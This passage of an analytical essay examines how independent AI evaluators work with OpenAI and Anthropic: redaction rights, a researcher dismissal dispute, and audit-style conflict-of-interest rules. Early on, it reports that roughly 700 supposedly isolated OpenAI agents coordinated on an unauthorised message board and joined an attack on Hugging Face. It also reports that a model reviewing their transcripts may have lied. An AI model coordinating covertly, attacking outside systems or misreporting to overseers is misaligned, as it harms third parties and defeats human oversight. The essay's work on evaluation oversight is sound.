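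METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators needed AI to read them and relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running Sol had taken part in the incident. METR found that Sol made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that it had lied. OpenAI supplied both the evidence and the main tool for reading it. A competitor's model would have been a useful check, though OpenAI might not have wanted a competitor to process its records.

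METR tested whether the transcripts were complete. It took 100 random messages that the agents had sent one another and looked for the transcript each one came from. It concluded that the agents in its dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. This test could reveal missing transcripts, but OpenAI had also supplied the messages.

The findings were unflattering to OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

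OpenAI agreed from the start that METR could give a general description of the work's scope and terms, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased others and marked them with curly brackets. At the top of the public report, METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the text says so.

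METR also disclosed that its need to stay on good terms with AI companies, and its wish not to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, affected its judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the report. It stands by its conclusions. Redaction marks would not reveal this influence, so readers cannot tell which passages would have been harsher without it.

### The dismissal of three researchers

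Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the inquiry. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him, without giving details, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR, but that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

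Balesni also linked his dismissal to his contact with outside evaluators. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he says OpenAI told him on an exit call that he had been speaking too much to third-party safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. Wang did not say she was given a similar explanation, but she warned colleagues that they could be fired next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups.

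OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals were "not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, adds that OpenAI described misconduct beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI has not published the details.

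Both accounts may be partly true. Talking to METR was part of Korbak's job, but that would not have entitled him to share everything he knew. Most companies would dismiss someone who deliberately passed on trade secrets. But OpenAI's evidence may be confidential, so outsiders can't judge whether the three broke the rules or whether the punishment was fair. The researchers also have an interest in how the public understands their dismissal.

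The effect on future evaluations depends only partly on who is right. An employee who sees a colleague dismissed after working with evaluators, and doesn't know exactly what the colleague did wrong, has good reason to tell evaluators less. The three researchers said the dismissals had already had a chilling effect. This is hard to verify because employees who keep quiet leave no record of what they would have said.

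The researchers published a letter urging OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators, and OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but OpenAI signed another agreement with METR in November, though with a narrower scope than METR had proposed.

### Negotiations over what evaluators may publish

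In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". But Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over publication. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control as of 5 October. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October.

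The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises could take secrets to competitors. One source said the proposals included having company employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. The second proposal would protect secrets, but it would also make comparing companies harder and leave evaluators more dependent on a single company.

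Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

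These replies don't entirely contradict Reuters' account. A company can give up the right to approve a whole report and still control much of it by deciding what counts as confidential. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in business, but an evaluator may need to warn the public about what it finds, which a consultant improving a company's accounting software usually doesn't.

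On 15 October, Anthropic announced more generous terms for METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. In the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the second, they see more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can still redact material and the evaluators can publicly challenge its redactions. In the third, they have similar publication rights and access like an employee's.

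METR was the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but could require narrowly defined redactions. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

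SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, started in the first tier and was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio wider rights afterwards. The other partnerships, including the one with Accenture's Faculty, were also at an early stage and had more limited rights.

Starting cautiously with an unfamiliar evaluator makes sense, because a careless one could publish something dangerous. But under this arrangement, the company also judges whether an evaluator has earned the right to publish without its approval, so a first-tier evaluator that hopes for promotion has a reason to avoid quarreling with the company.

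Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on risk. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison only partly fits, because bank inspectors have legal authority over the bank, whereas METR's staff depend on Anthropic's permission to be there.

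### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's longest investigation of 2026 examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems could design better successors without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, their abilities could grow faster than safety measures. Outsiders can't easily measure this because most of the relevant work happens inside the companies.

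Anthropic invited METR to review internal data and interview staff. The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of the report that METR published on 5 November. METR saw measurements from several stages of training, the computing power devoted to them, forecasts for future models and benchmark results for unreleased models.

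The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself, although human researchers still directed the work.

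Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. These answers came from informal polls and interviews. Programmers in METR's earlier trial overestimated how much AI helped them, which is a reason not to take the answers literally. The estimate of 1.9 comes from benchmark scores, so it does not depend on those answers.

In some ways, this result was unwelcome for Anthropic. While the assessment was under way, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) quotes Cotra, who thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like that its models are improving twice as fast, so the result is only modest evidence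 of METR's independence. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they do not seem to have simply confirmed what they already believed.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended substantially on the redacted material. METR freely published its overall conclusions about risk, but says Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

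Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote, "We redacted a lot", and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for moving faster, and so increase the risks that worried METR. He said METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions, many of which he shared, and that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis.

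The argument about risk is serious, because publishing a training method that doubles the pace of progress could let several competitors double theirs too. But both of McCandlish's reasons support the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic would have removed less if it had cared only about safety.

The redactions prevent readers from checking some central steps in the argument. METR reported seeing no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz says Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't judge whether METR overlooked one. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. A second expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same material. METR itself says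 the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

Even the estimate of 1.9 depends on information that outsiders can't reproduce. It uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and it includes scores for unreleased models. Outsiders can check part of the trend by testing released models, but those models alone don't clearly show the recent acceleration. The researchers who re-examined France's nuclear fallout faced a similar limit.

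McCandlish said this work had begun well before the embedded evaluations and was separate from them. The broad right to redact therefore does not show that Anthropic broke its October promise of narrow redactions. A better test will be the first report METR publishes under the new terms, especially if it contains a finding Anthropic would rather keep private.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to follow Anthropic in admitting independent evaluators and to give them "employee-like access" to internal systems. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the four would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on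 what each assessment needed. These could include source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from different stages of training.

thezvi quotes the terms at length:

| Assessor | Task | Time | Important limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Restrictions on staff interviews and on publishing what employees say |
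| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions | Not stated | One training run; a second assessment still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' inner workings during training | Not stated | Work intended mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

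Transluce's limit is especially restrictive because a model used only inside the company can still be dangerous. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running an internal model. If Transluce found a serious weakness in OpenAI's tests of such a model, it could tell OpenAI but not the public.

The METR assessment gives the evaluators more freedom within a narrow area. They can set their own priorities, choose their own searches and run experiments on the selected training run. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than the broad survey of misbehaviour that METR had proposed. A clean result would apply only to that run.

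Goodfire's task is closer to consulting. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but the main purpose of the work is to help OpenAI monitor and improve its models. Mowshowitz thought it resembled contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but that Goodfire turned it down. The work may make the models safer, but it is less useful as an independent assessment of OpenAI.

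Apollo's terms show most clearly how access to staff can affect what an evaluator can publish. OpenAI approves a list of employees with whom Apollo's team can speak freely. If anyone else contacts the team, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before discussing anything substantial. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

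Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. If the logs confirm this, Apollo can report it. If the logs no longer exist and OpenAI will not confirm what happened, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something relevant. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and employees' honest mistakes, but it also makes Apollo most dependent on OpenAI's cooperation when other evidence is weakest.

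Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, she said. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might learn of problems they had not known to ask about. Mowshowitz criticised the programme because none of the four assessments would check whether OpenAI followed its own safety commitments.

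Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, also objected that OpenAI could in many cases approve individual members of the research teams. The three dismissed researchers considered the programme a retreat from Altman's pledge. Balesni said that before he left, he saw outside auditors bargain with OpenAI for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly.

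OpenAI answered that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said evaluators could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and could request official statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord of September 2026, which calls for independent evaluation but does not specify how to do it.

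The programme probably satisfies that accord's loose terms, but it does not meet Altman's pledge on any ordinary reading of "employee-like". Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer, even with its exclusions. OpenAI's assessments still have some value. Nathan Calvin criticised the scope of METR's work as extremely narrow but considered the four projects reasonable collaborations if they led to broader ones. Apollo's four months run until about March 2027, so most of the evidence on how OpenAI uses its powers is yet to come.

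### What a report can reveal about its redactions

Evaluators and companies disagree about what to publish, even when both act in good faith. Usable instructions for a weapon are too dangerous to publish, and a technique that speeds up AI research may be as well. Removing such details can protect the public as well as the company, but it also prevents readers from checking the conclusion.

The problem is sometimes temporary. Once a company has fixed a security flaw, an evaluator can often describe it without helping attackers. Waiting helps less with a training method, which may remain valuable to competitors for years.

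Redactions can also mislead readers unintentionally. For example, an evaluator might call a system dangerous based on ten findings, seven that suggest danger and three that suggest safety. If the company removes six of the seven because they describe sensitive methods, the published report will contain one finding that suggests danger and three that suggest safety. A reader who weighs only the published findings may conclude that the system is safe. A note saying that the company removed six findings that supported the evaluator's conclusion would correct this impression, but readers still couldn't check those findings.

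METR discloses whether companies' redactions removed important evidence from its reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no company removed anything important to its conclusions beyond what the text notes. METR's November report says that Anthropic did remove important evidence. Because METR can publish either kind of statement, readers learn something from which one it publishes.

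A report without redactions may still depend on evidence the public cannot see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined part of an Anthropic risk report that had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but the report relied substantially on non-public internal tests and monitoring. METR therefore tried to mark each place where such evidence had influenced its opinion, which is more informative than a count of redactions.

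Such statements have limits. In the November report, METR said some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had told it to remove. An evaluator also can't describe evidence that the company never showed it. Apollo plans to partly address this by listing the questions it could not assess. Its agreement bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but OpenAI could still object to any confidential details the finding may contain. If the two sides disagree about whether a redaction is justified, Apollo can explain how the redaction affects the conclusions, but readers will have to decide whom to believe without seeing the evidence.

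## Which conflict-of-interest rules make an evaluator independent?

An evaluator's right to object to a redaction doesn't affect who is on its team, what shares they own or where they hope to work next. Other professions have long used conflict-of-interest rules to deal with such ties, but most of these rules remove only one of the reasons to please the client.

| Rule | What it is meant to stop | What can get round it |
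|---|---|---|
| Ban on ownership | Evaluators gaining when the client's value rises | Shares held by relatives or donors |
| Ban on result-dependent pay | A direct reward for a favourable finding | The hope of repeat business |
| Limits on other business | A client using a large contract to influence a small one | Business the client might offer later |
| Recusal, or stepping aside from one assessment | A person with a conflict influencing that assessment | Informal influence on colleagues |
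| Cooling-off period | People judging their recent employer, or softening a report to win a job | Ties that outlast the period |
| Rotation | Closeness to the client and reluctance to reverse earlier judgements | The firm's wish to keep the client when only its staff rotate |
| Disclosure | Readers trusting a report more than they should | Readers not knowing how far to discount it |

A laboratory paid a fixed fee can still lose income by reporting a bad result. Suppose it earns $50,000 a year from a factory whatever it finds, but the factory leaves 40% of the time after a bad report and 10% of the time after a good one. On average, a bad report then loses the laboratory $15,000 more in fees the following year than a good one. Rotation has a similar weakness. Gujarat's auditors could serve a factory for at most three years in a row, but the next auditor also wanted the factory's business.

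### Financial auditing after Enron

In 2000, Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other work. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) argues that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client.

Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules already barred auditors from owning shares in their clients and from charging fees that depended on the result. Neither ban affected Andersen's consulting income, and auditors did not always obey the bans. In January 2000, an investigation for the SEC found more than 8,000 breaches of the independence rules at PricewaterhouseCoopers, mostly involving investments. The profession largely policed itself, with the big firms reviewing one another. Deloitte gave Andersen a favourable review soon after Enron went bankrupt.

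Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It banned auditors from selling their audit clients eight kinds of service, including bookkeeping, the design of financial computer systems and internal auditing. Auditors can still sell other services, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years. If a company hires a member of its audit team as chief executive or in a senior finance post, the audit firm cannot audit that company until a one-year cooling-off period has passed.

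The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the SEC supervises. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least once every three years. It can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

Because the Act applied to all listed companies at once, researchers had no obvious comparison group in the United States. In 2016, Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of companies listed there. Some foreign governments let the board inspect these auditors, while others, including China, refused. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. The countries differed in other ways, but this is fairly good evidence that the prospect of inspection improves audits.

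Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox reported in 2011 that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies between 2001 and 2008. The firms that left tended to do poorer work than those that stayed, so the new regime probably improved audits partly by driving out weak firms.

The evidence for the ban on consulting is weaker. William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz studied companies that had to correct their published accounts before the Act. They found no consistent link between these corrections and fees for two services Congress later banned, internal auditing and the design of financial systems. Companies that bought more tax advice from their auditors corrected their accounts less often, perhaps because the auditors understood the companies better. But a study of corrections misses errors that nobody found, and the ban may still have made audits more credible to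 outsiders.

Some evidence for partner rotation comes from China, which also requires it every five years. Lennox and colleagues found that auditors there demanded more changes to a client's draft accounts in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. Auditors seem to be more careful when they expect a successor to look at their files. Replacing the whole firm costs more, because the new auditors have to learn the client's business from the beginning. In 2003, GAO advised caution about requiring firms to rotate, and the United States never did require it. The European Union now generally requires it after ten years, with extensions.

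These rules have not solved the problem. In 46% of the audits that the PCAOB inspected in 2023, its inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board often selects riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. An audit with too little evidence may also still reach the right answer.

The inspectors had conflicts too. According to the SEC, KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, partly from a board employee who was seeking a job at KPMG. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's charges over this and other misconduct.

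### Why disclosure is weak on its own

Disclosure is the easiest rule to follow, because nobody has to give up a job, a client or a shareholding. It relies on readers allowing correctly for the conflicts they know about. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested whether people do this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005).

In their experiment, 147 people were either estimators or advisers. The estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars and earned more for accurate guesses, but they saw each jar only briefly and from a distance. The advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30, and they then sent suggestions to the estimators.

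Some advisers earned more when their estimator guessed accurately, and others when their estimator guessed too high. In the second group, the researchers told only some estimators about their adviser's incentive.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
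| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |

When the researchers disclosed the conflict, the advisers raised their suggestions by another $4. The estimators became more sceptical, but only enough to offset $2.67 of the increase, so their guesses rose by $1.33. Individual guesses were less accurate after disclosure, and the estimators earned less. The average guess was close to the jars' average value of about $18, but only because the inflated advice happened to offset people's tendency to guess too low.

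Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers who expected estimators to discount their advice may have exaggerated to compensate, and that some may have felt misleading someone was more acceptable after warning them.

Later experiments showed that disclosure does not always backfire. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. Sah found in 2019 that disclosure could reduce bias when it reminded advisers of a professional duty to put clients first. So disclosure may work better by discouraging conflicts than by correcting for them.

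Expert readers may also ignore disclosures. In a trial at a medical journal, Leslie John and colleagues (2019) randomly chose which peer reviewers would see the authors' conflict-of-interest statements. Seeing the statements had no detectable effect on the reviewers' ratings of about 1,500 manuscripts.

An AI evaluator who publishes under her own name has more to lose from exaggeration than a stranger giving advice about coins. But her readers have the same difficulty as the estimators. If they learn that she used to work for the company, they still don't know how much that affected her findings, or even in which direction.

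### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for third-party evaluations, relies mainly on disclosure and includes a checklist for the evaluator to complete. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the standard's main clauses on independence. Section 2.2 requires that the company whose system is being evaluated "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation".

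Numbered questions under section 2.4 make this duty more specific. One is whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or a direct competitor. Another covers shareholdings, including any stake a competitor holds in the evaluator. The standard also covers shares held directly by an evaluator's spouse, equivalent partner or dependants.

Only the control clause is close to an outright ban. An evaluator who answers yes to the question about simultaneous employment could still meet the disclosure clause by stating the employment clearly.

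Evaluators can add stricter rules. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped write AEF-1 and published its own practices for following it. It accepts money from companies for some assessments but never lets payment depend on the result, and every public report discloses whether it received company money. It also doesn't let companies redact findings because they are unfavourable.

SecureBio's work on one of Anthropic's risk reports shows how these promises can conflict with a contract. SecureBio's practices say that it controls the analysis and wording of its public reports, but under its current terms it needs Anthropic's permission to publish, UA.News reports. A company with that power can withhold the whole review, so it doesn't need to redact an awkward sentence. SecureBio might answer that its practices apply to "model assessment", and that reviewing a chapter of someone else's report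 is a different kind of work.

Evaluators helped write the rules that apply to them. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), its staff contributed to AEF-1. Evaluators know the practical problems better than most outsiders, but they have a reason to prefer rules their own organisations can meet. The accountancy profession was in the same position before 2002.

### The five conditions in the open letter

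The open letter of 18 September 2026, published as the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), is stricter than AEF-1 in several respects. It is addressed to the AI companies and sets five conditions for embedded evaluation:

1. Frontier AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator and have no other significant commercial business with it. Payment never depends on the findings, and the evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses and mitigates its potential conflicts.
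2. Each company admits several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them explain publicly where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company has a limited time to make redactions, which may protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
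4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that would survive a dispute.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff.

The second and fourth conditions go beyond ordinary conflict-of-interest rules. If a company has three evaluators and one softens its findings, the other two may contradict it, but only if the three examine the same question and don't all want the company's approval. The fourth condition is there because a company can punish an evaluator it doesn't own or pay.

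The letter does not forbid evaluators from accepting fees from the company. It has no specific rule on donors or on the shares, earlier jobs or relatives of evaluators' staff. These would all fall under the general duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts.

Some evaluators who belong to the Forum work on terms that don't meet the letter's standards. METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which appeared a month after the letter. METR disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, so METR did not have "full editorial control". Anthropic used neither power, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. METR had agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced its more generous terms, and it expected different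 terms in future.

### Testing the alleged gaps

Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 is full of loopholes. People involved in the Forum responded to his first essay by pointing him to the standard, and he then searched it for ties an evaluator could have without breaking a specific rule. The table compares the six main gaps he alleges with the other protections available.

| Tie | AEF-1's specific questions | Other protection |
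|---|---|---|
| Recent job or consulting work | Cover current work only | AEF-1's general duty to disclose |
| Talks about a future job | Not covered | AEF-1's general duty to disclose |
| Competitor's stake in the evaluator | Disclosure required | The letter's condition on ownership and governance |
| Relatives' shares | Cover a spouse or partner and dependants | AEF-1's general duty to disclose |
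| Donors' shares in AI companies | Not covered, according to Bak-Coleman | The letter's general duty to disclose and mitigate |
| Hope of future access | Not covered, according to Bak-Coleman | The letter's condition on retaliation |

The general duty covers a job offer, which is plainly a potential conflict whether or not the checklist mentions it. Bak-Coleman claims only that no specific question would catch these ties, not that AEF-1 permits evaluators to hide them. But a general duty leaves the evaluator to decide what is relevant, and Bazerman and Loewenstein's work on auditors suggests that people judge their own conflicts badly, which is a good reason to ask specific questions.

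Bak-Coleman's most serious example concerns METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. The answer was literally correct, since a candidate is not yet an employee. His source for the talks is the report's disclosure section, so METR revealed the conflict even though the checklist had no question about it.

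Disclosure was a weak remedy here, though. GAO treats job talks like these as a threat to independence, and US law generally forbids federal officials to work on matters that affect a company with which they are negotiating a job. The timing made the conflict worse, because AI companies usually pay their staff partly in shares and Anthropic was planning to list its shares that month. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* said the listing could be the largest public offering ever. None of this shows that the evaluator changed a finding, but Anthropic's redactions had left readers unusually dependent on the evaluators' judgement.

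Two further examples concern evaluators who had previously worked for the company whose models they evaluated. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and is credited with work on evaluations and infrastructure in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI among other companies. According to Bak-Coleman, the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention Cunningham's previous job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could be used to persuade people, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on AI and mental health that evaluated GPT-4o.

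Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 asks about current work, while the scientific journal *PNAS* requires authors to consider competing interests from the previous 48 months. He found both jobs on personal websites and in OpenAI's own documents, so they were already public, but readers should not have to investigate every contributor to a report.

A former job can bias an evaluator for or against the old employer. *Wired* reported in December 2025 that Cunningham had left OpenAI after telling colleagues that its economic research was under pressure to become advocacy. Any bias he had may therefore have been against OpenAI. The job is equally worth disclosing in either case, but readers can't assume that former employees are lenient.

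The Goodfire example is weaker. Anthropic took part in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, a competitor of OpenAI would benefit from Goodfire's success. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose this, but its control clause covers only the company under evaluation. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and a minority investor often has little. Goodfire's work for OpenAI is also closer to consulting than to a public assessment, so Goodfire has less opportunity to damage OpenAI with a harsh verdict.

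Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares to his sister and then assesses the company. AEF-1 has no question that would reveal this. Extending the rule to siblings and parents would be easy, but an evaluator may not know what her brother owns, and a rule covering every friend and cousin would be impossible to check. It would be more practical to ask evaluators about any holdings they know of and to forbid them to transfer shares to avoid disclosure.

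### METR's policy as a reply

METR says it tries to mitigate conflicts where possible and discloses any that remain in its assessments. Its reasonable-outsider test is broader than AEF-1's checklist because it applies to any potential conflict among the staff on an assessment, so it could cover a past job, a job offer, a sister's shares or a close friendship. METR has also disclosed that it depends on staying on good terms with AI companies, a dependence that AEF-1's checklist does not cover.

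The policy's weakness is that METR applies the test itself. A reasonable outsider would probably trust an assessment less if one of its evaluators might soon work for the company. METR disclosed the talks, but a reader can't tell whether it considered removing the person or limiting their part in the work. Publishing the reason for each such decision would help, and METR could do so without naming anyone. Recusal also can't remedy donors' interests, because their money supports the whole organisation.

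Some of the Forum's own people have supported stricter rules. According to NPR, the Forum's chair is Conrad Stosz of Transluce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which he and several METR staff co-wrote, recommends cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and auditing, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and an official "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. Not every author endorsed every recommendation, but the Forum's members are almost certainly aware of the gap between these recommendations and the Forum's rules. The letter's signatories also acknowledge that their list of conditions is incomplete and that such conditions need enforcement.

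### How strict should exclusion be?

The objection to strict rules is that they exclude people who know what to look for. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR in 2022, and a lifetime ban on former employees would have kept her out. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR is already struggling to hire enough researchers. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop its AI Office held on both the qualifications and the independence of outside evaluators, which suggests that the office considers the two together.

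Suppose a system has ten serious flaws. A team of former insiders finds nine but plays down two out of loyalty, so readers learn about seven. A team with no ties finds six and reports them all. The insiders are more useful as long as they play down fewer than three flaws. But readers see only the final number, and the flaws the insiders play down may be the most damaging.

A team that mixes people with and without company ties could do better than a team of only one kind. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let experts with relevant company ties join the discussion of a medical guideline but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. An AI evaluator could similarly let a recent OpenAI employee suggest tests and interpret logs, while colleagues without ties decide which findings to publish and how to word them. This keeps most of the expertise, though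 a trusted expert can still steer colleagues away from a problem during the discussion.

The harm done by excluding someone also depends on the tie. Someone negotiating for a job can leave one assessment and return for the next if the talks fail, so excluding her usually does little harm. A ban on holding shares does more harm when the owner can't yet sell them. In AI, a long cooling-off period does the most harm of any rule, because knowledge of how companies train their models soon goes out of date. Sarbanes-Oxley's period is only one year, and a similar period for AI evaluators would be a reasonable start. During that year, evaluators could still assess companies that had never employed them, but they would have to disclose the tie if those companies compete with their former employer.

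Social ties and convictions are harder to regulate. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to the effective altruism movement. That movement has supported much of the field, so excluding everyone associated with it would remove many experienced people. It would also treat a general outlook as a conflict. Bak-Coleman argues that having individuals sell their shares or change their views isn't enough either, because the same donors, companies and evaluators remain connected. Bringing in evaluators from other backgrounds makes more sense for that problem than questioning each person's beliefs.

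Even if nobody on a team had shares or friends in the industry, or wanted to work there, their organisation would still hope to be invited back.

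## Who should choose and pay the auditor?

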